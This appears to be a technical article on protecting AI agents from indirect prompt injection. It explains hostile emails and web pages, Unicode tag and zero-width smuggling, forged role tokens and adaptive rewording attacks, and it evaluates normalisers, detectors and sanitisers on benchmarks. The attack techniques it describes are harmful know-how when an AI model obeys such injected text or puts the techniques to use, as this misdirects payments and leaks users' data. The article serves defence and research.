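# Cleaning and isolating untrusted input for AI agents

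## How text that an agent reads can direct its tools

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model uses external tools to work towards a goal. It can search a mailbox, open web pages, edit files or make payments on a user's behalf. Strangers write much of what it reads, since anyone can send an email to an inbox it watches or publish a page that its web search may find. Such material is untrusted input, meaning any content an agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written or altered. A language model may act on an instruction wherever it appears in the text, so a sentence in a stranger's email can trigger a payment that the user never asked for.

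Defenders use two approaches, cleaning and isolation. Cleaning changes the untrusted text before the model reads it, for example by deleting invisible characters or sentences that look like commands. Isolation limits what the text can cause, either by keeping it away from the model that chooses the actions or by restricting the tools. How well either approach works depends on how the agent runs.

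### The agent loop

Take a small company with an assistant that reads its supplier emails. The assistant can search the mailbox, send mail and make payments. An employee asks it to pay the invoices that arrived this week. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle at the heart of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and of agents in general. For the supplier assistant it runs like this:

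1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles the context: the whole text that the model receives when it produces its next output. At the start this holds the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the employee's request.
2. The harness converts the context into tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and runs the model on them. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that software outside the model carries out. Here it produces a call to search the mailbox for invoices.
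3. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the context, full text of the emails included.
4. The model runs again on the longer context. This time it produces a call to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number that it copied from an email.
5. The harness makes the payment, appends the confirmation and runs the model once more. The cycle goes on until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call.

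The model only writes text, and the harness acts on that text to interact with the bank. To take the money, an attacker therefore just needs to influence what the model writes next, which step 3 makes possible. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the bank's software.

The influence can also last. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an email that enters the context at one step remains there for later decisions. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which can still repeat a hostile email's instructions. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, similarly warns that when agents keep a memory between tasks, an injected instruction can stay in that memory and reappear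 in later decisions.

### One stream of tokens

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older problem in web security. The programmer Simon Willison came up with the term in September 2022, but he credits a social-media user with making the same connection four months earlier, by asking whether one could do "the equivalent of sql injection" to services built on the language model GPT-3.

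SQL is the language programs use to query databases. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard guide for web developers, attributes SQL injection to programs that insert a user's input directly into the text of a query. Suppose a web page looks up the account balance for whatever customer name a visitor types. If the program adds the typed name to the end of its query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the complete command in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the name in separately. If a visitor types SQL, the database treats it as a name to search for and finds no match, so it does no harm.

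A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder that a database uses to keep a parameter out of its commands. The harness labels the parts of the context, and Codex, for example, gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). But the labels reach the model as more tokens in the same sequence. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that a model processes all tokens through the same attention mechanism, the computation by which tokens influence one another, and that nothing built into the model separates instructions from data. If the model gives more weight to the operator's text than to an email, it does so because of its training, not because a rule enforces the distinction as it does in the database.

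*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how weakly models can rely on role tags. It wrapped the same passages in the tags of different roles and used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to see which role the model assigned to the text. Across four model architectures, writing style determined the assigned role, and the tag's influence faded as the model processed the passage. A model can therefore mistake a stranger's email for a user's request if it is written like one, whatever label the harness gives it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

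*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of such attacks is impossible in a model that maps instructions and data into one shared space of vectors with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice, and it applies only to models without that separation. Ordinary computers also hold code and data in one memory, and engineers made them tolerably safe by adding separation in the hardware, the running system and the programming languages at once.

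Some researchers are trying to build the separation into the model. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) compared pairs of small models trained on the same data. One model in each pair received the system prompt and user input as a single stream, and the other received them as parallel streams. The multi-stream models resisted prompt injection better, although their training included no attacks. The LLMON project trains an eight-billion-parameter model to carry out only the instructions that the prompt explicitly invokes. These models are far smaller than those in leading commercial agents, so for now a defender has to assume that an agent's model receives all its input as a single stream.

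In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. On this view, the model is an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its privileges, so developers should aim to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they do. Others reply that a defence that works 99% of the time is still worth having, since no security measure is perfect. Willison (2025) rejects that premise because correctly applied parameterised queries give complete protection against SQL injection, and argues that if they stopped only 99% of attacks, nothing people do online with a database would be safe. The argument is strong because attackers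 choose their inputs. A 1% failure rate would be tolerable if emails arrived at random, but an attacker can search for wording that gets through and send it every time.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types something that overrides the operator's instructions. Until 2023, most discussion assumed this case. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker doesn't need access to the system. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions placed in content that an agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications built on GPT-4. They found that text on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar even when the text was invisible to the person viewing the page.

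The delivery routes that Greshake and colleagues catalogued still cover most of what defenders worry about. An attacker can plant text where a search will retrieve it, send it by email, trick users into pasting it, or hide it in an image or an encoded string. A short injection can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues also considered an email assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and can send messages. It could leak the data automatically and forward the injection to other people's assistants, which would make the text a computer worm.

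An attacker who injects a prompt directly can mostly misuse only their own access, while one who injects it through an email can use the access of the person the agent works for. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model for the indirect attack. The attacker can tamper with websites, emails, documents and tool outputs, but cannot write the user's prompt or interfere with the model's training, and the user does not intend to harm the system.

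### Three hostile emails

Under that threat model, suppose that three hostile emails reach the supplier assistant along with the real invoices.

The hidden-text email looks like any other invoice, but its formatting code contains instructions for the assistant to search the mailbox for contracts and send them to an outside address. A person reading the email cannot see these instructions.

The instruction in the company-rule email is in plain sight. In the flat tone of an internal notice, the email states that company rules require a copy of all payment correspondence to go to an auditor, and it gives the attacker's address as the auditor's. It does not mention AI, and a new clerk might well comply too.

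The false-account email appears to come from a real supplier but gives the attacker's bank account as the supplier's. The assistant then pays the invoice, as the employee asked, and the money goes to the attacker. This is not strictly a prompt injection, because the email contains no instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that separating instructions from data would not be enough, since false data can still corrupt an agent's work through the arguments of its tool calls.

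A defence can act at four points between the inbox and the bank. First, software can change or block the email itself. Normalisation rewrites the text into a standard form by fixed rules, a sanitiser removes or rewrites suspect parts and passes on the rest, and a detector labels the whole email unsafe and blocks it. Second, the harness can limit what the deciding model sees by giving the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and cannot choose the agent's actions, and passing on only the amount, the invoice number and the account. Third, the harness can restrict which tools may run. It marks the context with a taint, a label recording the influence of untrusted input, and from then on refuses to send mail or asks the employee first. Fourth, a defence can limit what the tools can reach. A sandbox limits the files, networks and processes open to a program, and egress control limits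 where data may go, for example by letting the mail tool deliver only to addresses on an approved list.

Removing invisible text stops the hidden-text email but not the company-rule email. The false-account email gets through any amount of cleaning, and through a quarantined model, because that model has to extract the account number. A person who checks the payment would stop it, as would a payment tool that pays only accounts already on file. David C similarly puts more weight, in system design generally, on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious content away from the model.

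### Measuring a defence

Researchers score defences on attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defence in place. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. Das and colleagues report that an undefended agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and that attacks on it succeeded 35% of the time. A detector that halted the agent whenever it flagged an injection cut the attack success rate to zero, but the agent then completed 7% of its tasks.

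These figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that much of the field uses. It has four simulated settings (an office workspace with email and calendar, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools between them. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 cases (40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking). The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the money moved or the email went out in the simulation. The designers didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

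AgentDojo reports utility with and without attacks. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task and the attack causes no side effects. The 2024 models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without attacks, and attacks succeeded against the best of them in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked, so a low attack success rate can be a sign of a weak model.

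The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which adds longer tasks in which third-party text includes helpful instructions. These tasks are a harder test for any defence that discards every instruction it finds.

The choice of attack matters even more than the choice of benchmark. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an attacker revises an adaptive attack against the defence under test. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that thwarts any specific attack, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates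 as low as 1%, but an automated search that kept rewording the injection succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The attackers in these tests had ample computing power and could see how the system responded, which a fraudster who emails a company usually cannot, so the higher figure describes a worst case. It is still the better guide for an assistant that can make payments, because a fraudster can reword the email and try again.

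MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems and mitigations for them, gives security teams a common reference for such attacks. The American research organisation MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional cyberattacks (MITRE, 2023). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now has monthly releases and covers AI agents more widely. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) lists indirect prompt injection as technique AML.T0051.001. The release's mitigations include restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data enters the context (AML.M0030) and setting security boundaries around the agent's tools and data sources (AML.M0032).

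## Normalising text, markup and control tokens

A computer can store the same visible text in several ways. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, gives é its own number, or code point, U+00E9. But a program can also write é as a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). The two look the same, but a filter that searches for one misses the other. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, says programs should treat such pairs as equal and that normalisation is one of the easiest ways to do this. Normalisation doesn't analyse what a text means, unlike the learned sanitisers that look for injected instructions.

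*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) sorts the ways attackers disguise instructions by whether they target people, filters or the model. White text on a white background, one-pixel fonts and HTML comments hide an instruction from people. Encodings, misspellings and look-alike letters hide it from filters, which MITRE ATLAS lists as a separate technique. Rewording is aimed at the model's own caution. Normalisation can undo most of the tricks aimed at people and filters, but it can't undo rewording, because a reworded instruction is ordinary text.

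### A pipeline in eight steps

Suppose the supplier assistant's mail passes through a normaliser before the harness adds it to the context.

1. The normaliser stores the email exactly as it arrived, outside the context. Later steps lose information, and anyone who investigates an incident will want to know what they removed.
2. It decodes. Web addresses can write characters as percent codes, HTML can write them as entities, and Base64 writes any data as a string of ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. The normaliser turns all of these back into plain characters. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, advises treating decoded content as untrusted until something has explicitly classified it again.
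3. It applies NFKC, one of Unicode's four normalisation forms. The milder form NFC joins a letter and its accent into one character. NFKC does the same and also replaces variants such as full-width letters and ligatures with their standard equivalents.
4. It removes invisible characters. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening personal AI assistants, deletes zero-width characters (U+200B to U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF) and the bidirectional controls that change the order in which text appears (U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069). Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) have to go too. They form an invisible copy of the basic Latin alphabet, and according to Cisco's *understanding and mitigating unicode tag prompt injection* their only legitimate use now is in certain flag emoji. Variation selectors (U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF) normally choose between drawn versions of a character,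 but they can also carry hidden data.
5. It maps look-alike letters. To NFKC the Cyrillic а (U+0430) and the Latin a (U+0061) are different letters, which is correct. A separate table replaces the one with the other.
6. It drops comments and any element that the page's styling hides. The styling may sit in a separate file, so the reliable method is to render the page as a browser would and keep only the text that appears.
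7. It handles text outside the body. Alt text describes an image for people who can't see it, and the normaliser can delete it or keep it as ordinary untrusted text. A PDF can have a text layer that differs from the visible page, which software can catch by running text recognition on the page's image and comparing the two. Words that text recognition finds inside pictures go back to step 2. If the model looks at the picture directly, none of these steps touches what it reads.
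8. It removes forged role markers, strings that imitate the marks by which a harness separates the operator's turn from the user's.

Step 4 is still necessary after step 3 because tag characters survive both NFC and NFKC, as trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature* points out.

### One word through the steps

The payment tool has to match the harmless word "Café" in a supplier's name against a list of approved suppliers. In this email, the C is written as an HTML entity for a full-width letter, the a is Cyrillic, and a zero-width space separates the e from its accent.

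| Stage | Text after the stage |
|---|---|
| As received | `&#xFF23;` U+0430 U+0066 U+0065 U+200B U+0301 |
| Decode | U+FF23 U+0430 U+0066 U+0065 U+200B U+0301 |
| NFKC | U+0043 U+0430 U+0066 U+0065 U+200B U+0301 |
| Remove invisible characters | U+0043 U+0430 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| Map look-alikes | U+0043 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| NFKC again | U+0043 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 |

The first NFKC pass fixes the C but can't join the e to its accent, because the zero-width space separates them. Only a second pass produces the four code points on the supplier list.

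Running NFKC last would have handled this word in one pass. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) uses that order, stripping and mapping characters before applying NFKC. But that order fails on other characters. For example, a bold mathematical alpha (U+1D6C2) becomes a plain Greek alpha only under NFKC, which is too late for the look-alike table to map it. The simple fix is to repeat steps 3 to 5 until the text stops changing.

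### Order, nesting and the text the model receives

The order of the cleaning steps matters most for filters that search for forbidden strings. If the role-marker filter runs before the text is normalised, an attacker can get past it by writing the marker in full-width characters or putting a zero-width space in the middle. The later steps then convert the characters or remove the space, which produces the real marker.

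A later step can undo a protective edit. *enclawed* inserts a zero-width character before any line that could close a quoted code block early, and it does this after the step that deletes zero-width characters. In the reverse order, the normaliser would delete the inserted characters too.

A function that deletes tag characters may need to run more than once. Java stores characters with high code points, including tag characters, as pairs of halves. A post on the AWS security blog describes how an attacker can place a complete pair between two unmatched halves. When one pass deletes the complete pair, the outer halves join to form a new tag character. The function therefore has to run until it finds nothing more to delete.

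Nested encodings need repeated decoding. The string `%2541` decodes to `%41`, which decodes to the letter A, so a filter that decodes only once checks `%41` instead of A. Repeated percent or Base64 decoding always terminates because each round shortens the text. Decompression can expand data enormously, so the normaliser needs to limit its size and depth.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) describe a scanner that checks merchants' product descriptions before a shopping agent acts on them, but does not repeatedly decode and rescan the text. According to the paper's coverage table, the scanner handles Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, zero-width characters, HTML entities, full-width letters and comments, but not instructions in Base64 or URL encoding. It caught only some identifiers that an attacker had split across several fields. Louck and colleagues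 did not test compound encodings, such as compressed data inside Base64, which they think would need repeated decoding with a new scan at every level. The table does not show how often real attacks use these encodings. Still, language models can often read Base64 without help, so the agent may understand instructions that the scanner missed.

The harness should give the model the exact string that the detector approved. If the detector checks the normalised email but the model receives the original, everything that normalisation deleted reaches the model unchecked.

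The tokeniser, which converts text into tokens, can again make the model's input differ from the text that was checked. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, describes some that apply NFC or NFKC themselves and others that leave the characters unchanged. If the tokeniser applies NFKC, a checker may approve full-width letters that reach the model as plain ones. Applying NFKC before the check prevents this mismatch, because applying it a second time changes nothing.

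### Do models follow instructions nobody can see?

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on 30 trivia questions, each with a visible correct answer and an invisible instruction to give a different one. One version encoded each letter of the instruction as eight zero-width characters representing binary digits, and the other used one tag character per letter. Graves also varied how much the system prompt revealed about the encoding and whether the model had a tool for running Python code. Including controls, the experiment had 270 cases and produced 8,308 scored answers over repeated runs.

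Without the tool, no model followed the hidden instruction in more than 16.9% of cases. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 71.2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 20.6%, because a model that can run code can write a short decoder. These averages depend heavily on the hints. Without a hint, the rate was at most 1.1% without the tool and between 0 and 11% with it.

A stranger who sends an email can't edit the system prompt, so the unhinted figures are closer to the supplier assistant's situation. But they slightly understate the risk, because the sender could put a hint in the visible part of the email, which Graves did not test. The models tested are also older than today's leading ones.

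The encoding that models followed most often differed by company. With hints and the tool, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of the tag instructions, while Claude Opus 4 followed all of the tag instructions. A filter based on tests of a single model could easily cover the wrong characters.

### Hidden markup on web pages

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested cleaning in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a document collection and adds the best matches to the model's context. They built 6,200 pages styled like social media and planted instructions in five kinds of carrier. HTML cleaning removed hidden elements and risky attributes. Unicode cleaning applied NFKC and stripped control characters. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

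| Carrier | No cleaning | HTML cleaning | Unicode cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Text positioned off-screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Alt text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Labels for screen readers (ARIA) | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

Each kind of cleaning works on the carriers it targets and has almost no effect on the others, so a pipeline needs both. Neither had much effect on the screen-reader labels. The last column also includes a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, so it doesn't show the effect of cleaning alone.

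HTML cleaning left about a tenth of the attacks working, even on hidden text. Visible variants may account for much of this remainder, since they made up about half of the pages and a sanitiser that preserves visible text would leave them unchanged. The benchmark also includes about 200 PDF and vector-image pages, but Guo and Wei give no separate rates for them, so their results provide little evidence about those formats.

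Guo and Wei then compared the original attack texts with an adaptive set on 2,350 pages from real blogs, forums and product documentation. With the adaptive set, the success rate rose from 12.0% to 15.8% with HTML cleaning, from 19.1% to 22.2% with Unicode cleaning, and from 22.7% to 28.9% with no cleaning, so both kinds of cleaning still helped. HTML cleaning added only 31 milliseconds to a typical query of about one second, and Unicode cleaning added only 5.

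### How much of the original text comes back

Shill and Nandi studied whether disguised text evades AI-writing detectors, so their detection rates don't transfer to agents. But they also measured how well cleaning restores a disguised document to its original form, which depends only on the text.

After zero-width insertion, cleaning restored 97% of documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had changed characters that were already in the original. After look-alike letters were substituted, cleaning restored 31% exactly, but this figure understates how well it worked. The table of 47 look-alikes lacked one Cyrillic capital that resembles I, so a single missed letter could prevent an exact match in an otherwise readable document. When the attack replaced words with synonyms, cleaning restored none of the documents.

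Unicode publishes a larger look-alike table, with 1,861 mappings to basic Latin characters, which reversed more substitutions in tests but also altered more unattacked documents. On a second collection, with an attack that the small table didn't anticipate, the larger table reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the small one 61.8%. On the first collection, the larger table altered 15.3% of the unattacked documents, compared with 2.8% for the small one. The larger table can, for example, turn a look-alike of capital I into a lower-case l.

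Both collections were in English. Either table would do far more damage to a Russian or Greek email, where most of the letters it replaced would be correct. It is safer to replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets.

### Forged role markers

In open-weight models, short public strings separate the turns. The tokeniser converts each string into a reserved token that the model was trained to treat as a boundary. If a stranger's email contains the string that opens a system turn, the tokeniser may convert that too, and the model then receives the same token that the operator's own text would have produced.

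Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, could forge a reserved token in all 256 of the widely downloaded tokenisers they examined. The usual advice is to switch on an option that treats strings that match reserved tokens as plain text, but 56.6% of the tokenisers were still open to forgery with it on, because it covers only tokens that the model's publisher has registered as special. Many publishers hadn't registered the markers around tool calls and tool results, which an agent's untrusted input passes through.

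*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reserved tokens matter compared with text that merely looks like a boundary. The researchers placed a forged turn in a tool result and gave the model identical characters in two encodings, with the markers either as reserved tokens or as ordinary fragments of text. A control condition split harmless words elsewhere to equalise the token counts. Across 400 cases for each of two types of attack, ordinary encoding lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. On Llama-3.1, one type fell from 98% to 40%. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by at most 8 points, because that model recognised the forged turn mostly from its wording. A text log looks the same in both cases, so an operator has to inspect the tokens to know which version the model received.

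Yang and colleagues propose a fix in which the tokeniser has no table entry linking any string to a reserved token, and the harness inserts the reserved tokens directly. No wording an attacker tries can therefore produce a reserved token. None of 16,415 variations on the markers got through.

The guarantee covers only tokens, not the model's behaviour. When the system prompt contained only the task, a forged user turn still succeeded 92.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. Misspelled markers, which never produced reserved tokens, succeeded 93.0% of the time under every defence tested. The success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68.0%.

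The fix helped much more when the system prompt also included an instruction to treat the message as data. With that instruction, the fix cut the success rate of forged turns on Llama-3.1 from 98.3% to 50.0%, and of forged tool results on Qwen3.8-27B from 53.4% to 0.7%.

The reserved token seems to matter much less in these results than in those of Zhan and colleagues. The set-ups probably explain most of the difference. Yang and colleagues mainly put the forged turn in a user message and checked whether the answer contained a particular string. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool result and checked whether the model called the attacker's tool, which is closer to what an email assistant faces.

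Zhan and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. When the markers were encoded as ordinary text, the best of six fixed respellings succeeded 53% of the time on Llama-3.1. A search through more than a hundred alternatives found one that succeeded 92% of the time, nearly as often as the attack did without the defence. On three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar internal representation.

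Deleting the marker strings is cruder, but it removes the look of a boundary along with the token. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the forged user turn's success rate to 74.6%. However, deletion interferes with tasks that involve the markers themselves. On 200 such tasks, including copying and counting markers, models scored 2.2% after deletion and 59.9% with the new tokeniser. This would matter for a coding assistant that reads documentation on language models, but hardly at all for a supplier inbox.

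Some applications get partial protection by accident because they build prompts with web template software that escapes HTML, which turns angle brackets into harmless codes. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) ran 5,760 trials on four models and found that escaping protects only against marker styles that rely on angle brackets. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate of attacks using one such style fell from 56% to 12%. Attacks that used plain role names followed by a colon succeeded every time, with or without escaping. Developers who rely on the default setting get no warning of this limitation.

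### What normalising costs

NFKC changes characters that people use on purpose. UnicodeFYI's *NFKC (Compatibility Composition)* gives the example of the superscript ², which becomes an ordinary 2, and warns against storing documents in this form. This can change the values on an invoice, where 10² becomes 102 and a quantity of 1½ becomes 11⁄2.

In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) store the text of nearly a million digitised library books in the milder NFC form and compute an NFKC version only for comparisons, such as finding duplicate passages.

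An agent can't copy that arrangement directly, because the checker would read one version of the text and the model another. It can come close by checking both versions and passing on the NFC text only if both are clean. The model then receives checked text with its fractions intact. A tokeniser that applies NFKC itself would undo the benefit, so the operator needs to know whether the model's tokeniser does this.

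Invisible characters can also be part of correct spelling. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) inside many words, such as between a verb's prefix and its stem. Graves warns that stripping every zero-width character would break Indic scripts and emoji built from several joined symbols, and suggests targeting the patterns that encoding schemes produce. One such rule keeps a single joiner between two letters of a script that uses it and deletes longer runs. An attacker could still hide a little data in the single joiners that remain. An operator whose suppliers all write in English can delete every zero-width character, but one that receives Persian or Hindi text has to accept either a small hidden channel or some misspelled words.

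### What normalising guarantees

After the pipeline has run, ordinary code can confirm that the text contains no tag characters, comments or reserved tokens. An attacker can't change that result by rewording the text, so the guarantee holds against adaptive attackers as well as static ones. But it covers only the carriers that someone has listed, so a rule that keeps known visible characters and drops everything else is likely to stay effective longer than a list of forbidden characters.

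The guarantee doesn't cover plainly worded text. Of the attacks that still worked against Guo and Wei's defences, 49% were commands in the visible body of the page. Louck and colleagues tested attacks that contained no command. In one example, a merchant's description falsely stated that the cheaper product had been discontinued and that a more expensive one was its successor. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, claims like this made the shopping agent switch to the more expensive product 73.3% of the time. These claims contain no odd characters or hidden markup, so the normaliser returns them unchanged, as it does the company-rule email.

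## Finding and removing injected instructions

A detector or sanitiser has to judge what the text means to catch a plainly worded instruction. If a genuine invoice quotes an earlier message in which a stranger planted a malicious instruction, a detector that catches the instruction also blocks the invoice. A sanitiser removes only the instruction, so the assistant can still pay the invoice.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

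Almost everything an agent reads is harmless, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 emails, web pages and other tool results, one of which is malicious. A detector that catches the attack but also flags 1% of the harmless results would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true one. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would still be about 100 false alarms.

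A single task can also involve many tool results. If an agent reads 20 of them and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 18% of tasks will have at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Published tests are too small to confirm the false-positive rates this would require. When a detector makes no mistakes on n harmless documents, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless documents, but AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks.

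Das and colleagues argue for sanitising because a false positive then removes only a few words and the agent can carry on. The same thousand errors become a thousand emails that each lack a phrase, which is usually much less harmful but harder to notice. A blocked invoice leads to a phone call, but a deleted line about a credit note may go unnoticed until the company has overpaid.

Long documents make detection harder still, because the injection is a tiny part of the text. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on six sets of documents from LongBench, a benchmark with inputs of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every document, clean or not. PromptGuard flagged no clean documents but missed 50% to 99% of the attacks.

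### What counts as suspect

A filter can look for malicious text, for any instruction addressed to an AI, or for anything irrelevant to the user's task.

Malice is hard to define because it depends on context. A request to send payment records to an outside address is an attack if it comes from a stranger, but may be routine if it comes from the company's accountant. A filter trained on known attacks can also end up detecting little beyond their stock phrases.

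A filter that removes any instruction to an AI doesn't have to judge intent, since there is no reason for an invoice to contain instructions for a language model. But it still has to work out who a sentence is addressed to. "Please pay within 30 days" is an instruction to the customer, and the assistant needs it. The filter also removes helpful instructions, such as a software project's notes for coding agents.

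A filter needs the user's request to judge whether text is relevant. It can then keep a to-do list when the user asked about one and remove the same list from a page about hotel prices. It is most likely to miss hostile text that looks like a step in the task.

### Hand-written rules

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, combine a check on where each action sends money or data with an ingress stage, which cleans tool results before the model reads them. The ingress stage uses fixed rules and no language model:

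1. It removes forged conversation turns, together with the text inside them.
2. It replaces other suspect passages with a neutral placeholder. These are passages wrapped in the template of AgentDojo's standard attack, text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a tool call, and claims that a payee's bank account has changed.
3. It keeps the text removed by its instruction rules as evidence. A small language model can later reinstate some actions that the destination check refused, but never one whose destination appears in that evidence.

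AgentDojo's standard attack presents the attacker's goal as an important message that the agent must deal with first. With SPILLWAY in place, the attack succeeded in none of 2,847 cases across three models and the benchmark's four settings. Its success rate against undefended agents averaged 30.5%.

This result is little evidence of how well the rules themselves work, because they include the attack's own template and, on one model, Qwen3-8B, the destination check already kept successful attacks at zero without them. On that model, the sanitiser helped by raising the share of tasks completed under attack by about 10 percentage points in both the Slack and travel settings, because a model that never reads the injected instruction doesn't use its steps on the attacker's task.

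Hand-written rules are fast, and an auditor can read them. But they only catch wording that someone anticipated.

### Tagging each token

Das and colleagues' sanitiser, CommandSans, labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not. It uses a 279-million-parameter encoder, which labels text rather than generating it.

1. To make the training data, GPT-4 marked the instructions to an AI in 4,000 harmless samples from two public datasets. It left instructions to people unmarked. The researchers checked 100 samples per run by hand and found fewer than 5% mislabelled on average.
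2. The encoder learned to reproduce these labels.
3. In use, the encoder labels each tool result, and software deletes the tokens that it labelled as instructions.

A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on about 5,400 artificial tool results with injected prompts, and on text with random characters and HTML tags inserted. The table shows results, in per cent, for a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo under the standard attack.

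| Defence | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.07 | 46.89 | 34.67 |
| Blocking detector | 7.22 | 7.80 | 0.00 |
| Sanitiser trained on malicious text | 79.38 | 53.95 | 21.92 |
| CommandSans | 74.23 | 63.01 | 5.80 |
| CommandSans* | 77.32 | 63.75 | 3.48 |

CommandSans* stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had worked without it, and the agent remained useful. When there were no attacks, the agent completed eight more of the 97 tasks with the sanitiser than without it, but this may be chance. The same sanitiser reduced attack success from 4.95% to 0.74% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 16.02% to 0.84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while utility without attacks fell by four to five percentage points.

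The third row of the table supports looking for instructions instead of malice. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the sanitiser in that row was trained on labels that marked whole prompts as malicious, while the CommandSans labels marked individual passages.

Results also differed widely between settings, which the averages don't show. CommandSans* cut attack success from 62.5% to 2.1% in the banking setting, but left it at 11.4% in the travel setting. With the plain version, the travel figure was 22.1%.

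BIPIA, another benchmark, hides instructions in emails, tables, articles and code. On its email tasks, the plain version cut attack success on GPT-4o from 68.5% to 5.5%, and CommandSans* only to 18.5%, so the extra training data didn't help everywhere. On its code tasks, neither version did much, and the plain one only lowered the rate from 35.5% to 35.0%. Das and colleagues inspected these cases and found that the sanitiser had neutralised the instruction but left the malicious code that came with it. That code can still do harm if a coding agent copies it into a project.

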